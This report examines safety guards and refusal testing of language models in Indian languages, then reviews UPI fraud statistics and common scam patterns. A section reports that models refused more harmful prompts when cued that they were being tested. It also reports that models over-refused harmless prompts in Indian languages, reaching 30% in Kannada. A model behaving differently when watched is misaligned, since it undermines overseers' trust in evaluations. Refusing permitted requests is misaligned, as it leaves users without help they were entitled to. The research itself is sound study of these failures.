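Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of their output guard on PolyGuard's benchmark. The guard performed worst in Hindi, with an F1 of 64.2 compared with 87.1 in English. It missed 22.2% of harmful Hindi replies (4.6% in English) and flagged 12.8% of safe ones (4.7% in English). Because only about a sixth of the test replies were harmful, roughly 45% of the Hindi replies it flagged were safe. The guard could perform worse on new text, because the team used its mistakes on this benchmark to design extra training examples.

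None of these guards has a published score for Hinglish, and fraud is usually part of a broader label.

| Guard | Indian languages in training | Tests on romanised or mixed text | Fraud as a harm category |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | Ten | Only by outside researchers, in Bengali | Yes, but no separate score |
| CultureGuard | Hindi | None among its main benchmarks | Yes, in the same list of categories |
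| UnityAI-Guard | Seven | No separate score | Under non-violent crime; output is only toxic or neutral |
| PolyGuard | Hindi | Mixed text, and romanised Bengali by outside researchers | Under non-violent crime |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual | Hindi | None; each training example is in one language | Yes, with social engineering |

Bramhecha and colleagues list code-mixed language among their dataset's strengths, but they describe no step that would produce it. UnityAI-Guard's web page can convert text typed in Latin letters into native script before classification, and the team's sample request is a romanised Hindi insult. *PolyGuard* reports that most guards did considerably worse on one set of mixed-language prompts than on the English versions. Those prompts, from Yoo and colleagues, combine up to ten languages, so they are a poor substitute for Hinglish prompts.

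### An outside test in Bengali

*BanglaShield* provides the best evidence on script. It tested IndicGuard, PolyGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts in Bengali script, in romanised text, and in Bengali mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. None of its researchers helped build the three guards. Software produced the mixed and romanised prompts, and nobody checked them by hand.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts missed: Bengali script % | Mixed % | Romanised % | Safe prompts flagged: Bengali script % | Romanised % |
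|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

Code-mixing made little difference to the share of unsafe prompts that IndicGuard and PolyGuard missed, but romanisation roughly doubled it. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more unsafe prompts in romanised text, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones.

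In *BanglaShield*'s test, IndicGuard had an F1 of 75.8 on prompts in Bengali script, well below the 87.8 on its own test. PolyGuard, which had no Bengali training data, scored 77.4. Different definitions of harm may explain part of IndicGuard's drop, since *BanglaShield* counts insulting prompts as unsafe even when they ask for nothing harmful.

The researchers also calculated how often models would still comply with harmful requests if a guard screened the prompts first. Without a guard, six general-purpose models complied with an average of 35.8% of harmful requests in Bengali script. IndicGuard would have cut this to 16.5%, PolyGuard to 19.6% and Llama Guard 3 to 27.5%. In romanised text, IndicGuard would have cut the rate only from 34.0% to 22.6%. These rates are approximate, because the two judge models agreed on whether a model had complied in only 48.2% of cases before a third model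 settled the disagreements.

IndicGuard reduces compliance with harmful requests in Bengali script by less than its detection rate suggests. It flagged about 72% of these requests, so compliance would have fallen to about 10% if its misses were unrelated to the main models' failures to refuse. Compliance fell only to 16.5% because IndicGuard tended to miss the same requests that the models failed to refuse. Some of these requests may not be clearly harmful.

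*BanglaShield* trained its own guard on all three forms, and the guard missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in each. This test also used data from the training source. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints that software put into fixed templates, so a classifier could recognise many of them by template alone. Comparing versions of the guard is more useful. A version trained only on Bengali script scored 87.2 on that script but 39.4 on romanised text, where a version trained only on romanised text scored 80.2. Guards probably need romanised examples in training, which translation into native script does not supply.

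### Delay and false alarms

An input guard can delay the start of every reply. If an output guard needs the complete reply, the application must either hold the reply back or show it unchecked. Lenin and colleagues avoid this by scoring each token as it arrives. On an Nvidia H100 processor, each step took 22 to 24 milliseconds, whether the guard was following one reply or 64, so the guard slows the main model only if that model generates tokens faster than that. The multilingual version acts only after three suspicious tokens in a row, so some harmful text can reach the user first. Bramhecha and colleagues describe IndicGuard as suitable for real-time use but publish no timings.

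False alarms are probably the bigger problem. Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their guard flagged "kill the lights" and the word "crack" when it was the name of a pastry. Hindi has many similar phrases, such as *mar gaya* ("I'm dead"), which people say when they have forgotten something. Beniwal and colleagues warn that some North Indian surnames can look toxic to South Indian users and vice versa, which is one reason they select a model by language.

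Labels in the training data can also teach a guard to block legitimate requests. One published IndicGuard example, a Marathi request for help with an essay supporting the British Raj, is labelled as unsafe identity hate. In the *BanglaShield* test, IndicGuard blocked 63.1% of the Bengali prompts that were offensive but deserved an answer.

IndicGuard also flagged 10.6% of the safe prompts in Bengali script. At that rate, a bank's assistant that received 10,000 ordinary messages a day would wrongly flag about 1,060 of them. The real number could be lower, because 122 of the 698 safe prompts came from safety benchmarks and may sound more dangerous than banking questions. Operators can adjust how strict some guards are. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's multilingual guard, has a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe, according to the *Qwen3Guard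 Technical Report* (2025).

A fraud category adds a risk of false alarms. The category is meant to catch requests for help committing fraud, whereas a scam classifier detects scams in incoming messages. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine is making a safe request, but the pasted text contains the language that a guard is trained to associate with fraud. If the guard blocks the request, the user is not warned that the message may be a scam.

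## How far the safety measurements can be trusted

A published refusal rate depends on more than a model's safety training. The model may behave differently when it detects a test, the judge may mislabel its replies, and a label such as "safe" may cover replies that differ widely. Any of these can change the apparent safety gap between English and an Indian language.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

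A safety test is a good guide to everyday behaviour only if the model responds to testers and ordinary users in the same way. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In English, models that mention a test in their written reasoning tend to refuse more harmful requests, as Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*.

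Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, looked for the same effect in Indian languages. They took 199 harmful English prompts from a public Indian dataset and had Claude Opus translate them into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They dropped a 200th prompt because Claude declined to translate it into Hindi. They also used 200 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. Native speakers checked a small sample of the translations.

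Each prompt followed the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" and one of five cues. The table shows how much each cue changed the refusal rate compared with the deployment cue, averaged over all models and languages.

| Cue | Content of the added note | Harmful prompts (points) | Harmless prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | None | – | – |
| Monitoring | The company logs replies to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
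| Safety review | A safety team reviews logged replies for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Test tag | A machine-style tag, always in English, marks the session as a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Explicit test | This is a formal safety evaluation, and unsafe replies count as failures | +13.8 | +3.9 |

Four open-weight models answered every prompt with every cue in all six languages, giving 47,880 replies. Google's Gemma 4 31B judged whether each reply was a refusal, without seeing the cue or the model's name. The next table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused, first with the deployment cue and then with the explicit test cue.

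| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9 → 87.9 | 79.9 → 91.5 | 76.4 → 91.0 | 74.9 → 87.9 | 91.5 → 94.0 | 93.0 → 98.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9 → 91.5 | 76.4 → 89.4 | 70.4 → 89.4 | 64.8 → 88.4 | 66.8 → 85.9 | 63.8 → 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9 → 84.4 | 78.9 → 86.9 | 78.4 → 94.0 | 59.8 → 78.4 | 64.3 → 84.9 | 65.8 → 88.4 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 → 89.4 | 80.4 → 92.5 | 79.9 → 93.5 | 80.4 → 88.4 | 76.9 → 87.9 | 77.9 → 89.4 |

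The explicit cue raised refusal in all 24 combinations of model and language, and only the rise for Gemma 3 in Telugu was small enough to be chance. The average rise was 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. Models had slightly more room to improve in the Indian languages, but this does not explain the whole difference, since the cue eliminated about 58% of non-refusals in those languages and about 47% in English.

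An explicit test cue can hide a gap in refusal rates between languages. With the deployment cue, Qwen3's refusal rate for harmful prompts was 17.1 percentage points lower in Kannada than in English, but with the explicit test cue the gap was only 2.6 points.

However, the explicit cue reveals the test and also defines complying with a harmful request as a failure, which is close to an instruction to refuse. Comparing the monitoring and safety review cues is fairer, since both state that replies are logged and neither mentions a test. The safety review cue produced more refusals than the monitoring cue in all 24 combinations, but the average difference was only 4.6 points, and only four of the differences were statistically significant on their own. This comparison is also imperfect, because the safety review cue reminds the model that usage policies exist.

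Subtracting 13.8 points from the refusal rates in other studies would also be a mistake. Benchmarks such as *IndicSafe* send their prompts without any such note, so any effect would depend on whether models recognise a test from the prompts alone, which Garg and colleagues did not measure. If models recognise harmful benchmark prompts as tests, the rates with the deployment cue are too high as well. Findings from research in English differ on how much this awareness matters. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned a test behaved much the same as usual.

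The four models have between 24 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the two that have one. Larger models that reason before answering may be better at recognising tests, and may respond differently when they recognise one.

### No single direction for the language gap

The results for the deployment cue also show that a single average gap between English and Indian languages is misleading, because individual models can differ widely and in opposite directions. On average, the four models refused 77.8% of harmful prompts in English and 75.0% in the Indian languages. Gemma 3, however, refused 71.9% in English and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen3 refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada.

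Across all five cues, ten of the 20 comparisons between an Indian language and English were statistically significant. In three of these, Gemma 3 refused more often in the Indian language than in English. In the other seven, the two Qwen models refused less often. Sarvam-M showed no significant difference in any language. In Hindi, for example, it refused 80.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 82.4% in English. But it was much less safe in Indian languages than in English on Mondal and colleagues' persuasive prompts, so whether a model is equally safe in two languages can depend on the prompts used.

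Gemma 3 refused 14.5% of harmless prompts in Kannada but only 1.0% in English, so its high refusal rate in Kannada is not purely a sign of better safety. Qwen2.5 refused fewer harmful prompts in Telugu than in English (64.3% against 75.9%) and more harmless ones (15.0% against 2.5%).

Every model refused more harmless prompts in every Indian language than in English, and all 20 differences were statistically significant. The over-refusal rate never exceeded 4.0% in English with any cue, but it reached 30.0% for Gemma 3 in Kannada with the test tag, the highest rate in the study. The tag is in English, so adding it to Indian-language prompts also made them mixed-language, which may have contributed to the effect.

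### How well judges agree with people

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's judge for *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o, had an average kappa of about 0.64 with human annotators. Gemma 4, the judge in the October study, reached 0.91 with a native speaker in Hindi, 0.56 in Telugu, and between 0.85 and 0.88 in the other three Indian languages.

These scores do not show that Gemma 4 is the better judge of Hindi. Its task was easier, because it mainly had to separate refusals from compliance, whereas GPT-4o had to choose between four overlapping labels. The native speakers could also see Gemma 4's label before marking it correct or incorrect, which may have made them more likely to agree. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's annotation spreadsheet, by contrast, had no column for the judge's label. Each native speaker reviewed 320 replies, but these came from only 16 prompts, so a few unusual prompts could change the result considerably.

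In Telugu, the reviewer disagreed with 68 of the 320 labels, and four prompts accounted for 46 of these disagreements. Without those four prompts, the disagreement rate would fall from 21% to about 9%, close to the 7% in Tamil. In all 68 disagreements, Gemma 4 had labelled the reply a refusal and the reviewer considered it compliance. The refusal rates in Telugu, including Gemma 3's 91.5%, may therefore be too high.

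A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, did not reveal this problem. It labelled 7,200 of the replies, and its kappa with Gemma 4 was 0.88 in Telugu, about the same as in the other languages. The two models may have agreed because they made the same mistakes, or the Telugu reviewer may have been unusually strict. Gemma 4's instructions counted a safe alternative as a refusal, but a reader could reasonably see some of those replies as help. With one reviewer per language, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

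Such errors matter less for the main result about test cues, because that result compares replies in the same language. If the judge overcounts refusals equally with both cues, the direction of the change stays the same. On the replies that both judges labelled, the explicit cue raised refusal by 16.2 points using Gemma 4's labels and by 13.7 points using GPT-6 Luna's. Comparisons between languages are more vulnerable, because the judge may overcount refusals more in one language than in another.

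Human labels are also imperfect. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of 0.67 between their annotators, only slightly higher than the agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators most on harmful instructions (0.71) and least on tricky or ambiguous prompts (0.56). In a separate check of 400 replies, GPT-4o labelled 33 unsafe replies "safe" and 15 harmless replies "unsafe". If those 400 are representative, the true share of unsafe replies in *IndicSafe* is about 4.5 points higher than the published 18.7%.

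### The same reply in two languages

When a judge model labels a Hindi reply differently from an English one, either the model being tested or the judge may be behaving differently in Hindi. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) isolated the judges' behaviour by giving them the same replies in different languages. GPT-4o mini answered 356 English prompts, Google Translate translated the prompts and replies into five languages, including Hindi and Telugu, and six judge models labelled every version. Any change in a judge's labels between languages therefore came from the judge or the translation, not from the model that wrote the replies.

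On 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar harms, the judges almost always agreed on whether a reply was a refusal. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.90 in English, 0.93 in Hindi and 0.92 in Telugu. They agreed less on whether a reply was safe, at 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. The fall from English to the Indian languages looks larger than it is because most replies got the same label. Raw agreement on safety was 92% in English and about 90% in both Indian languages.

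The other 300 prompts asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. On these prompts, the six judges agreed about safety no more than expected by chance, even in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Its labels for the same reply matched across languages only about 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which had written the replies, gave every reply the same label, so its labels always matched across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one reply "safe" in English but "unsafe" in Hindi because it lacked a warning, although the English version lacked one too.

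These results support comparing languages by refusal rates rather than by broader safety ratings. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* supports the same conclusion for English, Chinese and Spanish. In its check of 185 replies, both judges agreed with people more about refusals than about harmful compliance. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that the best judge in one language is not necessarily the best in another, so a judge also needs checking in each language separately.

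### How judge errors create or hide a gap

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies to harmful prompts in English and 1,000 in Telugu. The invented figures below show what a judge would report in four situations.

| Situation | Replies that are harmful | Harmful replies the judge catches | Harmless replies it flags | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, accurate judge | 200 | 190 | 16 | 20.6% |
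| Telugu, same behaviour, judge misses harm | 200 | 120 | 16 | 13.6% |
| Telugu, same behaviour, judge flags too much | 200 | 190 | 120 | 31.0% |
| Telugu, worse behaviour, judge misses harm | 320 | 192 | 14 | 20.6% |

In the second and third rows, the model behaves the same as in English, but it appears safer in one row and more dangerous in the other. In the last row, the model gives harmful replies 60% more often in Telugu than in English, but the judge's results show no difference.

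Researchers could not tell from kappa which of these had happened, because it is about 0.66 in both the second and third rows and 0.64 in the last, close to the average in *IndicSafe*. To correct the reported rate, they need to know what share of harmful replies the judge catches in each language and what share of harmless replies it flags. In the second row, the judge catches 60% of harmful replies and flags 2% of harmless ones, and the reported rate is 13.6%. The true rate is therefore (13.6% − 2%) / (60% − 2%) = 20%.

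The correction works only if enough native speakers label enough replies, including enough harmful ones. If people check 100 replies and only five are harmful, missing two of them instead of one lowers the estimated catch rate from 80% to 60%.

### Refusals, harmful replies and confused ones

Even an accurate judge can give a misleading result if it has the wrong labels to choose from. Volunteers in Cohere Labs' research community found this when they tested Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. They based the prompts on recent news about cybercrime, AI-enabled fraud, violence and other harms, and native or near-native speakers checked the prompts.

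Tiny Aya refused 66% of the prompts, but it would have scored 96% for safety if its replies had been labelled only as safe or unsafe. The difference came from the roughly 30% of replies that were confused, which contained no harmful help but do not show that the model had detected a harmful request.

Safety that comes from confusion may disappear as a model's language skills improve. Leaving out the confused replies, Tiny Aya refused about 94% of the time (66 of every 70 replies). If an improved version understood every prompt and kept the same habits, harmful replies would rise only from about 4% to 6%. If it complied with every request that had confused it before, they would rise to 34%. Cohere Labs cannot predict which is more likely. Its account gives no number of prompts and does not separate Hindi from Romanian, so the 30% figure for confused replies is not an estimate for Hinglish.

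The same replies would also produce very different failure rates depending on what a study counts as a failure. For Tiny Aya, a study that counts harmful replies would report about 4%, while one that counts every reply other than a refusal, as *IndicJR* did with its harmless tasks, would report 34%.

Some studies count confused replies as safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), whose languages include English and Hindi, told its judges to count incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical replies as safe. The judges agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time, but their "safe" label still doesn't distinguish a coherent, safe reply from nonsense.

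In the October study, Gemma 4 could label a reply "unusable", but it gave this label to at most three of the 199 replies to harmful prompts for each combination of model, language and cue. It was also instructed to count a reply with no substantive help as a refusal. Some of the apparent refusals in Telugu and Kannada, including those of harmless questions, may therefore be failed attempts to answer.

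Incoherent replies can also be mistaken for compliance. Qwen2.5 reached the length limit in 21.6% of its replies to harmful prompts in Kannada and 20.0% in Telugu, but never in English. Refusals tend to be short, so most of these unfinished replies were probably among the 25 to 26% that the judge did not count as refusals. They could contain detailed harmful help or the same sentence repeated until the limit. If many were repetitive nonsense, the low refusal rates make Qwen2.5 look more dangerous in these languages than it was.

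Better labels are available. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety study of African languages, rates both how a reply handles the risk and how well it is written. It separately labels replies that avoid harm only because they are incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language as "incidental non-assistance". The AI safety institutes added a "not applicable" label during their joint exercise, and Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for invented facts, off-topic replies, gibberish and mixed languages. More labels give judges and annotators more chances to disagree, so studies that adopt them will also need native speakers to check more replies in each language.

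## What the fraud records show about UPI payments

Official records show how many UPI frauds people report and the amount of money involved. They don't show whether a language model helped the criminal or could have warned the victim. The figures come from several reporting systems, whose totals differ widely.

### UPI fraud by year

The government publishes UPI fraud figures by financial year, from April to March, in written answers to members of parliament. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025) covers the years up to November 2025, when the total for 2025-26 so far was 10.64 lakh cases and ₹805 crore. Kashmir Life's *UPI Frauds Spike to Rs 3867 Crore, Cases Cross 53 Lakh* (2026) reports a later answer that extends the count to 15 March 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated using the payment volumes in Prokerala's *Nearly 55.5 crore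 users onboarded on UPI by June* (2026).

| Financial year | Cases (lakh) | Amount (₹ crore) | Average per case | Cases per million UPI payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 4.07 | 242 | ₹5,900 | 8.9 |
| 2022-23 | 7.25 | 573 | ₹7,900 | 8.7 |
| 2023-24 | 13.42 | 1,087 | ₹8,100 | 10.2 |
| 2024-25 | 12.64 | 981 | ₹7,800 | 6.8 |
| 2025-26, to 15 March | 16.29 | 1,226 | ₹7,500 | about 7 |

Two weeks before the end of 2025-26, fraud cases were already 29% above the previous year's total. The number of UPI payments grew by 30% over the full year, so the risk per payment hardly changed and remained about a third lower than in 2023-24. Cases averaged about 5,400 a day from December to mid-March, up from 4,400 a day earlier in the year. Growth in payments or late reporting could explain some of this increase.

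In 2025-26, about one fraud was reported for every 140,000 UPI payments. Because people use UPI often, this amounts to roughly one case for every 340 of its 55 crore or so users. The true rate is probably higher, because many victims never tell their bank. *India Consumer Scam Report 2025* (Falvey and Hackwood, 2025) describes an online survey of about 500 Indian adults for GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Of those who had been scammed, 40% reported it to a bank or e-wallet, and 14% reported it to nobody.

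The low rate of reported fraud per payment also makes screening difficult. A system that wrongly stopped one in 1,000 legitimate payments would stop about 1,000 of them for every seven reported frauds.

### Why other totals are much larger

Indians lost ₹22,845.73 crore to cyber fraud of all kinds in 2024, three times the previous year's figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026). The 2024 total is about 23 times the UPI figure for 2024-25 and matches complaints to the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, a Home Ministry website. The RBI's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) lists 24 lakh portal cases for 2024 and 28 lakh, worth ₹22,931 crore, for 2025.

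The portal had only about twice as many cases as the UPI series, so most of the difference comes from the size of individual losses. The RBI reports that transactions above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of the portal's cases but 98.5% of the money. If those shares held in 2025, the smaller cases averaged about ₹2,200 and the larger ones about ₹1.8 lakh. UPI has daily limits, so criminals who persuade someone to hand over lakhs probably move much of the money by other kinds of bank transfer.

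Three other records cover parts of the same problem. Banks file fraud returns with the RBI, and the Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) gives the totals. The RBI's annual report leaves out frauds below ₹1 lakh (Outlook Business). Police figures count registered cybercrime cases (Ranjan, 2026, *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*).

| Record | Period | Cases | Amount (₹ crore) | What it counts |
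|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPI series | 2024-25 | 12.64 lakh | 981 | Reported UPI frauds |
| Cybercrime portal | 2024 | 24 lakh | 22,848 | Complaints about fraud by any payment route |
| Banks' fraud returns | 2024-25 | 1.45 lakh | 822 | Card, internet and other digital payment frauds |
| RBI annual report | 2024-25 | 13,332 | 517 | Similar frauds of ₹1 lakh and above |
| Police | 2024 | 1.02 lakh | – | Registered cybercrime cases of every kind |

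Adding these figures would count some thefts several times. A person who loses ₹2 lakh over UPI may complain to both the portal and the bank, and police may then register a case. The periods also differ, since the portal's figures cover calendar years.

The banks' returns are the easiest to misread. In July 2024, the RBI changed its rules so that banks report only payment frauds they conclude were committed against the bank itself. The number of reported cases fell 98%, from 2.93 lakh in 2023-24 to 5,997 in 2025-26, and only 355 of those were UPI frauds. The UPI series has more than 16 lakh cases for 2025-26, so the drop in the banks' returns is not evidence that fraud fell.

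The UPI series probably comes from a different RBI database, the Central Payments Fraud Information Registry. According to Business Standard, all regulated companies must report payment frauds to this registry. The parliamentary answers do not define UPI fraud, so it is unclear how consistently banks include payments that victims approved themselves.

Totals over several years need the same care. Kashmir Life's headline pairs 53 lakh cases from five financial years with ₹3,867 crore from only four of those years.

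### How much money comes back

Victims can report a fraud on the portal or by calling the national helpline, 1930. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Recovery and Refund of Defrauded Amounts* (2026), the complaint enters a system that connects police with banks, police trace the money from account to account, and banks put a hold on whatever is still there. The victim then applies through a separate online module to get the held money back. Speed matters because banks cannot hold money that the criminals have already withdrawn.

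The most specific recovery figure comes from Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026), which reports that only 6.66% of ₹3,588 crore, or about ₹239 crore, was recovered between 2021-22 and September 2025. The ₹3,588 crore almost certainly comes from the banks' fraud returns, which add up to ₹3,555 crore for the four years to March 2025. Those returns list very few UPI frauds, so 6.66% is not a recovery rate for UPI.

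Recovery rates for card and internet fraud in the same returns are similar, at 7.4% in 2023-24 and 5.8% in 2024-25. The rate rose to 28% in 2025-26, but by then the new reporting rule had reduced the total to ₹36 crore. The Ministry of Finance adds that the RBI keeps no data on how much money is frozen, recovered or refunded to victims.

The portal's results look better. Ranjan reports that its system has saved about ₹11,000 crore since 2021, while scams totalled more than ₹55,000 crore. If the larger figure includes the saved money, the system saved about a fifth of the total. This share is not a refund rate either, because money that a bank has blocked may take a long time to reach the victim.

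Compensation depends partly on who approved the payment. The RBI's 2017 rules limit a customer's losses from unauthorised transactions, such as a transfer made by a thief with a stolen password. The RBI (2026) has extended the rules to other kinds of fraudulent transaction and added compensation for small losses, but the changes do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Under the new scheme, an eligible customer can receive 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower, and can use the scheme only once. The Ministry of Finance also mentions a limit of ₹50,000, apparently the largest loss that qualifies, so someone who lost several lakh would probably get nothing. Compensation for the average UPI fraud would be about ₹6,400.

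### Who approves the payment

The RBI calls a fraud an "authorised push payment" when criminals deceive or frighten a customer into sending the money. It considers most digital payment fraud to be of this kind and describes account takeover fraud as negligible. In an authorised push payment fraud, the security checks at the customer's bank work as designed, because the real customer enters the correct PIN on their own phone.

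Falvey and Hackwood's survey suggests that account takeover is more common. Among scam victims, 30% had encountered a takeover or the theft of a password or one-time code, the same share as for QR-code and payment-link scams. Only 17% had encountered someone posing as a government or police official. The survey covers scams over a lifetime and may include stolen social media accounts, so it does not directly contradict the RBI. These shares come from only about 265 victims, so they are uncertain by five or six percentage points.

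Four common patterns show how the line between authorised and unauthorised payments works in practice.

### Digital arrest

A digital arrest relies on fear of the police and usually develops in stages:

1. A caller posing as a police officer or other official tells the victim that a parcel, phone number or bank account in their name is linked to a crime.
2. The call moves to video, where the supposed officials may wear uniforms and show forged documents.
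3. They order the victim to stay on the call and tell nobody.
4. They demand a transfer, often describing it as a check on the victim's money that will end in a refund.
5. The victim approves the transfer, and the criminals move the money through "mule" accounts, which belong to other people.

Indian law has no procedure for arresting someone over a video call, yet scams that fake such "digital arrests" account for nearly 8% of the ₹52,976 crore lost to cyber fraud in six years. Sharma reports these figures from a meeting of India's National Human Rights Commission in *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years* (2026). The digital arrest losses come to about ₹4,200 crore, slightly more than all the fraud in the UPI series since April 2021. Unless UPI fraud is badly undercounted, most of the money lost to digital arrests must move by other routes.

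(The six-year total is itself lower than the ₹56,085 crore that the RBI's figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to, probably because it comes from an earlier count.)

Current payment rules do little to stop a digital arrest, because the victim passes every security check. Approval by a trusted person could help, since it would bring in someone outside the call. In April 2026, the RBI proposed requiring this for non-merchant transfers above ₹50,000 by customers aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, though they could opt out. According to Deccan Chronicle, the RBI's November draft rules make such approval optional and do not extend it to UPI. Officials at the Commission's meeting suggested alerts or interruptions during unusually long calls. The telecom regulator also asked for rules on WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, where most digital arrests now take place. Hindustan Times reported in July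 2026 that the government was exploring a dedicated law after the matter reached the Supreme Court.

### Collect requests, QR codes and false payments

In this pattern, the victim expects to receive money. A supposed buyer contacts someone selling a used item, or a caller promises a refund or cashback. The criminal tells the victim that, to be paid, they must scan a QR code or accept a request. The victim is then prompted for their UPI PIN, and entering it sends their money to the criminal.

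In another version, the criminal sends a fake payment message or screenshot and claims to have paid too much by mistake. No money has arrived, so a victim who "returns" the difference is sending their own money.

The victim authorises the payment in both versions. The rule that nobody needs a PIN to receive money protects only people who know it. NPCI ended collect requests between individuals from 1 October 2025, but merchants can still send them, and the change does not affect QR codes. A payment app can also show the account holder's name before the customer pays, though this is little help to someone who expects to deal with a stranger.

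### Messages about bank verification or unpaid bills

Banks have to verify their customers' identity and update the records, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). Criminals send fake KYC reminders warning that an account will be blocked unless the customer updates their details. Other messages warn that the customer's electricity will be cut off that night because of an unpaid bill. Both kinds of message include a link or a phone number.

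Some victims authorise the payment themselves, to cover a small fake fee or bill. Others enter their details on a fake website or install a fake app, which lets the criminals attempt a payment. The 2017 liability rules are more likely to help this second group, although a customer who shared a PIN or a one-time code may still bear the loss.

UPI ties an account to a particular phone and mobile number, so a stolen PIN is not enough to use it from another phone. The RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Digital Payment Security Controls) Directions* (2026) require banks to use multi-factor authentication, look for fake apps and get them taken down. According to News On AIR's *Nearly 55.5 Crore Users Onboarded on UPI as of June* (2026), UPI also has safeguards against unauthorised changes of mobile number.

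The telecom regulator has told banks to make service calls from numbers beginning with 1600, which helps customers recognise a fake call but does not help them judge a WhatsApp message or a link.

### Fake customer care and screen sharing

In UPI fraud, the victim often makes the first contact. Someone with a failed payment or delayed refund searches for a helpline and finds a number that criminals have planted. In the GSMA survey, 19% of victims said a search advertisement or sponsored link had played a part in the scam.

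The supposed agent offers to fix the problem and asks the caller to install an app that shares the phone's screen. The agent can then see account details and one-time codes, and some of these apps also let the agent control the phone remotely. The agent may ask for a small test payment, or tell the caller to enter a PIN to "confirm" the refund.

The victim may approve the payment without understanding it, or the criminal may make it with stolen details. A bank may struggle to tell which happened, because the payment comes from the customer's usual phone. In its 2021 security rules, the RBI told banks to detect remote-access apps where possible and block logins to the banking app while one is present. The RBI has also proposed a "kill switch" that would let customers stop all digital payments at once, but it acknowledges that the switch may fail if a fraudster has temporary access to the phone.

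### Checks on accounts and payments

Many official countermeasures look for suspicious accounts rather than suspicious messages. MuleHunter.AI, developed by an RBI subsidiary, assigns risk scores to accounts that may be moving stolen money. According to a parliamentary answer reproduced in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), 29 banks use it. Seven banks are testing a platform that pools their data to flag unusual payments, and NPCI offers all banks a system that can decline suspicious transactions.

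The telecom department credits its own, separate risk indicator with preventing suspected fraud worth more than ₹5,000 crore (India Blooms, 2026). Some of the payments it stopped may have been legitimate, so the figure does not measure money saved from criminals.

Unlike language models, these systems rely mainly on accounts, payments and phone numbers, so they should work equally well whether the criminal writes in English, Odia or Hinglish. They are weaker against a new mule account or a payment that looks normal for the customer.

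Delaying payments is another approach that doesn't depend on language. British payment companies can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, and banks in Singapore impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after certain risky actions. In April, the RBI proposed a one-hour delay for non-merchant transfers of ₹10,000 or more, but the November draft left it out, according to Deccan Chronicle. The delay could have protected nearly all the money in the portal's cases, though it could have helped in fewer than half of those cases. Customers could have bypassed it by approving a payment or recipient in advance, and criminals could have talked victims into doing so.

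The RBI also proposed that an account could receive only about ₹25 lakh a year without extra checks. This would make each mule account less useful, whatever the victim believed when sending the money.

### Three points at which a language model could matter

A language model could first help a criminal by writing the lure, fluently and in languages the criminal does not know. If the model refuses, the criminal has to write the message themselves, reuse an old one or find another model, so the benefit of a refusal is hard to estimate, especially since a single message can go to thousands of people. The model may also have little reason to refuse, because a fraudulent reminder about an unpaid bill looks much like a genuine one.

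Refusals probably matter less for digital arrests, which depend on long conversations. According to Sharma, an officer of the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) told the Commission's meeting that large-scale digital arrests come from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and involve human trafficking. This suggests people still do much of the talking, though a model could help them with scripts or translation.

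The second point is when the message arrives, and a model on the phone or a chatbot the recipient consults could judge whether it is a scam. Among the victims in the GSMA survey, 46% mentioned messaging apps as a channel, 37% SMS and 32% voice calls, so written messages are part of many scams. Bank-verification and bill messages suit this check best, because the false claim is in the text. A QR code contains little text to judge, and a digital arrest may begin with a call. How accurately models detect scams in Indian languages is a separate question from how often they refuse to write them.

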